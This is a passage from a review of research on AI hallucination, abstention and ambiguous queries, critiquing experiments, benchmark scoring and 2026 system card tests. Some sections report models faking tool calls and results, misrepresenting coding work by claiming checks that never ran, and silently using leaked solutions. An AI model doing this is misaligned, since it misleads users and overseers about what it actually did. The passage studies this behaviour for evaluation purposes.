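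The most precise experiment on documents, *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), changes only how specific they are. It asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them a short page about the drug. It took 130 questions whose pages contained the answer and edited those pages in two ways. One version replaced the disease with the broader family it belongs to, so "familial hyperlipidemia", for example, would become "hyperlipidemia". The other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models chose from five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

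Averaged over three small open models, abstention was 17.4 percentage points lower when the page contained the family name than when the sentence giving it was removed. Wrong answers rose by 5.1 points. Every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so correct answers must have risen by about 12.3 points. The effect was larger in the same experiment with questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate one another. Abstention was 27.7 points lower and wrong answers rose by 6.7 points, so correct answers must have risen by about 21 points.

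Rayeed and colleagues present this mainly as a failure, in which a broad term leads models to guess when they should abstain. But about seven in ten of the additional answers in the edited pages were right. The family name was evidence, and the models seem to have combined it with what they had learned in training. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on the use, and a doctor would not want an assistant that gets about three in ten such guesses wrong.

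The guesses were much worse on pages that had only ever contained the family name. The three models were right on 45% to 59% of the questions they attempted on these pages, compared with 84% to 95% on pages that gave the exact disease. Background knowledge may explain why the guesses were better on the edited pages. Without any page, one model could answer 65.7% of the questions whose pages gave the disease but only 39.6% of those whose pages gave just the family. This again shows why editing the same item is more informative than comparing two groups of items.

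The models' confidence was a poor guide to which guesses were good. One page says only that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, and the answer key is one particular type, *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models in the wider study chose some bacterial pneumonia rather than abstaining, with confidence of up to 100%. An instruction to abstain when the page gave only a broad category raised abstention on such pages by 15.2 points. But abstention also rose by 14.0 points on pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family, and by 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact answer. The models apparently became more cautious in general, without getting much better at recognising the pages the instruction was about. This result is less encouraging than Mohammadi's, perhaps because it is harder to notice that an answer is too broad than that it is missing.

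The multiple-choice format also excluded the most sensible answer. Someone who has read only that moxifloxacin treats pneumonia should answer "pneumonia" when asked what it treats. In a smaller test without options, models answered such questions with the name of the disease family, such as "pneumonia", 17.5% to 45.0% of the time, and never gave the exact disease. A grader whose answer key is "*Klebsiella* pneumonia" might mark "pneumonia" wrong, although it is true and the page supports it.

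### Documents with a false detail

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an experiment that tests models on 1,000 questions, each under four conditions. The passages contain the answer, contain it in a weaker set of evidence, lack it, or give a plausible but incorrect answer instead. The models should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the other two. Mohammadi reports that explicitly telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

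It is debatable whether the last condition shows a failure to read the evidence. Only one of the five passages contains the false answer and the others contain no answer, so a model that repeats the false answer is faithful to its documents. To abstain, it would have to distrust the passage because of what it already knows, whereas most tests that supply a document reward trusting the document over prior knowledge. The missing-evidence and misleading-evidence scores therefore measure different abilities, and their average would be hard to interpret.

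### Agreement between repeated answers

If models rarely reveal their assumptions, a user might try to find them by asking the same question several times. A model that is unsure what a question means might interpret it differently on different attempts. Several methods for detecting vague requests and unreliable answers depend on this idea. In the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, for example, a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent.

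Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the idea on programming tasks, where answers are easier to compare. They counted two programs as the same if they gave the same output for every test input, even if the code differed. One task asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed items, but doesn't explain what "maximum" means if the list contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of any kind, while the benchmark's hidden tests required the largest whole number.

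The main experiment used 378 short tasks from the MBPP benchmark, along with versions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each of three models generated ten programs per task. The table shows the share of tasks for which all ten programs behaved the same way.

| | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
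| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 56.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 50.3% | 57.4% |

So for at least half of the tasks, nothing in the ten attempts showed that the description had more than one reading. This agreement didn't mean the models had worked out the intended reading. Across the models and types of task, between 23% and 55% of the rewritten tasks produced ten matching programs that all failed the hidden tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini, the published figures imply that when all ten programs matched, they were wrong on about 46% of the ambiguous tasks and 87% of the contradictory ones.

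"Wrong" here means that the programs didn't match the original task, which the models never saw. A contradictory description may give no fair way to choose between its requirements. A model that has to choose one reading does best by always choosing the most likely one, so unanimity isn't a fault in itself, though it hides the fact that the model made a choice.

On average, answers to the rewritten tasks differed from each other 2.79 times as much as answers to the originals, so a user who sees two different programs still has good reason to reread the description. Agreement between programs, however, is weak evidence that the description is clear. Richter and Papadakis simulated a tool that asks a clarifying question only if GPT-4.1-mini's programs differ. The tool raised the success rate on the ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, but the rate with the original descriptions was 75.8%. On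 23% of the ambiguous tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything.

More attempts make a second reading more likely to appear, but the gain is slow. If a model chooses that reading with probability *ε* on each attempt, the chance that *k* attempts all miss it is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. For ten attempts, this falls below 5% only if *ε* is at least 26%, so they could miss a reading that the model chooses one time in five. Lowering that 26% threshold to 1% takes about 300 attempts, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model always takes "the Giants" to mean the baseball team, it will give the same answer all 300 times.

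## Patterns in large query sets and developers' own tests

Controlled experiments can show that missing information causes wrong answers, but someone has to edit every question, so the experiments tend to be small and somewhat artificial. Researchers can also look for patterns in very large sets of unedited questions, and AI developers can test their models on prompts that resemble what users send. These approaches cover a wider range of questions but make it harder to isolate the cause of an error.

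### Which questions get wrong answers

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for features of a question's wording that are associated with wrong answers. They analysed 369,837 queries answered by GPT-4o and recorded 17 linguistic features, such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. GPT-4o also labelled most of the features, using a short definition and five examples for each.

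Watson and colleagues took their queries, which they call "real-world", from 13 question-answering datasets, not from the logs of a deployed assistant. This matters especially for vague questions. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in SQuAD, one of the largest of these datasets, while looking at a Wikipedia passage, so a question that is vague on its own may have been clear to its writer.

To measure risk, GPT-4o first paraphrases each query. A filter removes paraphrases that drift too far from the original, and GPT-4o then answers six of the rest. Each answer gets a score

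*h* = 0.6*J* + 0.3*F* + 0.1*B*,

where *J* is a language model's yes-or-no verdict (1 or 0), *F* is a fuzzy string match and *B* is a measure of word overlap, both between 0 and 1. An answer with *h* above 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The paper doesn't explain why a close match would raise a hallucination score, so the formula as printed may have a sign reversed. In either direction, the verdict alone decides the label. If *J* is 1, *h* is at least 0.6, and if *J* is 0, *h* is at most 0.4, so the other two measures can never move an answer across the cut-off.

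A query is "safe" if none of its six answers count as hallucinations, "borderline" if one to three do, and "risky" if four or more do. The table shows how some features relate to these labels.

| Feature of the query | Odds ratio | Adjusted change in the chance of "risky" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks specificity | 2.38 | +19.9 to +21.2 |
| Has several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8.3 to +10.3 |
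| Refers to something not in the query ("this pattern") | 1.24 | +5.9 to +7.1 |
| Has a key word with several senses | 1.10 | +1.4 to +1.6 |
| Uses rare words | 1.10 | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| Is answerable | 0.33 | No estimate |

An odds ratio of 2.38 means that the odds of a worse label are 2.38 times as high for queries that lack specificity as for otherwise similar ones. For example, a 25% chance of a worse label would rise to 44%. The odds ratios are not adjusted for dataset. The figures in the last column are adjusted for dataset, task format and the other features, and the ranges come from two methods of comparing similar queries. Watson and colleagues give no adjusted figure for answerability because GPT-4o labelled 93% of the queries answerable, which left too few comparable queries without that label.

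Lack of specificity has the largest adjusted effect, and its odds ratio stayed well above 1 whichever dataset the researchers left out, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one odd dataset. The adjusted effect of references such as "this pattern" is small, but it covers only what the reference adds beyond lack of specificity, and questions with such references usually lack specificity too. The small effect therefore need not conflict with the experiment in which Sadi and colleagues removed referents.

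### How much of the pattern comes from scoring

The verdict *J* depends on the dataset's reference answer. The judge's instructions allow different wording, and any item if the answer key is a list, but the judge has no way to accept a sound answer based on an interpretation of the question that the key doesn't cover. Six correct answers about the Giants team missing from the key would make the query count as risky, just as six invented years would.

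The judge can also choose only between "correct" and "incorrect", so a request for clarification would presumably count as a hallucination. Watson and colleagues recommend that systems send risky queries to "a clarifying step", but a system that did so would probably do worse under their scoring.

A rough calculation shows how large these effects could be. If GPT-4o knows the answer to 70% of questions, whether clear or vague, its odds of a wrong answer to a clear question are 30 to 70. On a vague question, it must also choose the answer key's reading, which it does with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.71, it matches the key on about 50% of vague questions, so its odds of being marked wrong are about even. The odds ratio is then roughly 2.4, close to the published figure, although the model makes no additional false statements. The pattern could therefore arise without any extra invention, but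 the calculation doesn't show that scoring explains all of it, because the published ratio concerns labels based on six answers.

Using six answers also penalises consistency. Suppose two models can answer every query correctly under any reading, but each uses a reading that doesn't match the key 30% of the time. If the first model's reading varies independently between paraphrases, it gets a "risky" label on about 7% of vague queries. If the second uses the same reading for every paraphrase of a query, it gets that label on 30% of them. When the wording gives no further clue, always using the most likely reading is the better policy, but it produces more extreme labels.

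The feature labels also have problems. The definition of "answerable" includes having an answer in "widely-known facts", which a model is more likely to know. Some of the low risk of answerable questions may therefore reflect how well known the answer is rather than how clearly the question is worded. One published example of an unanswerable question asks in which year Beyoncé would take a break from music, although her break in 2010 is well documented. One of the examples given to GPT-4o labels "What is the weather like in Java?" as ambiguous between the island and the programming language, although few readers would confuse the two here.

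Task format made a large difference. GPT-4o's answers were risky for 8.0% of queries that came with a passage and 44.5% of open questions without one. The two sets of questions differ, but both include the SQuAD questions. Comparing the answers to each SQuAD question with and without its passage would be closer to the paired experiments on missing information.

Watson and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause, and they did not test whether rewriting the queries would help. The results are useful for deciding which questions to check, but can't show how many of the wrong answers were made up.

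### What developers test

Developers have access to real conversations and can test situations that question sets leave out, such as a missing attachment. They publish some of the results in system cards, which describe the testing of a new model. Three cards from 2026 contain relevant tests. Anthropic published one in April for Claude Mythos Preview. In September, it published *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same month.

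| Test | What the model gets | What counts as a failure | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations (OpenAI) | A chat in which a user reported a factual error | Any factual error, or a repeat of the reported one | Not disclosed |
| Broken search (OpenAI) | A task that normally needs search, but no working search tool | Not mentioning the problem in the final message | Not disclosed |
| False premises (Anthropic) | Two questions about something that doesn't exist | Rejecting it in one answer and accepting it in the other | Not disclosed |
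| Missing context (Anthropic) | A request that relies on absent material | Inventing the material | Not disclosed |
| Behavioural audit (Anthropic) | Simulated conversations and computer tasks | Inventing or materially misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages | Claude Mythos 5 |

The failure descriptions are short, and neither company publishes the detailed rules that a grader would need for borderline replies in these tests.

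### Errors that users reported

OpenAI tests for factual errors using de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the errors users had flagged. The improvement was largest at low reasoning settings.

These prompts are closer to ordinary use than quiz questions are, but OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because the conversations are unusually prone to hallucination. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.6 Sol's, the test includes cases chosen because that model failed, while none were chosen because Astra failed.

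User reports could supply some of the context that an answer key lacks. A user who asked about the football team and got an answer about the baseball team knows which one they meant, and their report might record it. But users can report a true statement as an error because they don't believe it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it checks the reports, or whether an answer that starts with "if you mean the baseball team" would count as an error.

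### Questions about things that don't exist

Anthropic tested whether models go along with made-up concepts, theories and research. Each item appears both as a direct question about whether the thing exists and as a question that assumes it does, such as "How is X typically applied?" If a model rejects X in the first form but explains its uses in the second, Anthropic counts the pair as dishonest.

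The direct question is a useful control because it helps separate ignorance from going along with the user. A model that wrongly affirms X both times is mistaken but consistent. Claude Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models tested. *Overview*, an independent summary of the card, reports that the model pushed back on false premises 80% of the time.

"Dishonest" may be too strong for some of the failures, because the two forms of the question also give different evidence. "Does X exist?" suggests that the asker has doubts, while "How is X applied?" suggests that they have come across X somewhere. A librarian who had never heard of a theory might doubt it if a student asked the first question, but assume that the student had read about it if asked the second. That inference would be reasonable. It might justify a reply such as "I don't know this theory, but if it is a version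 of game theory, it could be used to study auctions," though not inventing the theory's applications. Anthropic doesn't say how it would grade such a reply.

### Missing tools and attachments

The April card's tests of missing inputs use two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so. In the other, the prompt mentions an attachment that isn't there, refers to an earlier conversation that never happened, or contains an unfilled template field. Anthropic wants the model to acknowledge the missing context and ask for it.

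On both sets, Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and result, as if the command had run. Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command users could run themselves. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is unfair, however, because Anthropic selected prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate.

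A fake database result is plainly an invention, since the model had nothing to infer it from. Missing context can be less clear-cut. If a user asks for comments on a household budget but forgets to attach it, a model could reply, "I can't see the file, but most budgets should include a line for repairs." That reply invents no figures, but a strict grader might still fail it because it doesn't ask for the file. A reply that comments on the user's "high grocery spending" should fail under any rule.

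OpenAI's test with a broken search tool has a clearer criterion, because a model fails only if it doesn't acknowledge the problem in its final message. A model that mentions the broken search and then guesses wrongly would pass, while one that answers correctly from memory without mentioning it would fail. Benchmarks of short questions usually score only the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

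In a related test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims of checks that were never run. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. The models ran without the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage such behaviour, so the result does not estimate what users see.

Anthropic and OpenAI classify similar behaviour differently. If a model claims to have used a tool that it doesn't have, Anthropic calls this an "input hallucination", which suggests that the model has a mistaken belief about its situation. OpenAI classifies false claims of tool access as deception. We can't tell from the claim alone which description is right.

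The meaning of "hallucination" varies even within one company. In September, Anthropic used "input hallucination" to mean inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier messages. This definition covers both misreading and invention, though "materially" allows for harmless additions. The audit used about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed another and a third scored the result. Claude Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. But the scoring model rated nearly every session on this measure, including those on unrelated subjects, so the average is useful mainly for comparing models.

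### Credit for abstaining

For questions asked without documents, Anthropic reports a net score that subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, as the AA-Omniscience Index does. On the public part of the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, or 57 on the index's scale of −100 to 100. The best score when the benchmark launched in November 2025 was 4.8 on that scale, though that score was for the full set of questions.

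Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The extra correct and incorrect answers nearly cancelled out, so its net score was lower by less than the margin of error. Users might prefer the newer model if they can easily check its answers and the older one if they can't, but the net score barely reflects this difference. It also gives no extra credit for a clarifying question or a stated assumption.

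### Evidence about where an answer came from

Anthropic has also tested whether models disclose the source of an answer. It gave them coding tasks whose solutions they could find in the files, for example in an earlier version of the code. Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The solution could be correct, so an ordinary test of the code would not reveal the omission.

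A more direct approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes the activity at a given word in ordinary English. One pattern it found was "fabrication awareness", in which the model made something up and the description indicated that the model represented it as fabricated. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of Mythos 5.1 and had already been flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

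If the descriptions are accurate, this method could help show whether a model inferred "their son" from the chat or added a stock detail, which a label can't show. Researchers could first test it on summaries whose origin they had already established by editing the chat.
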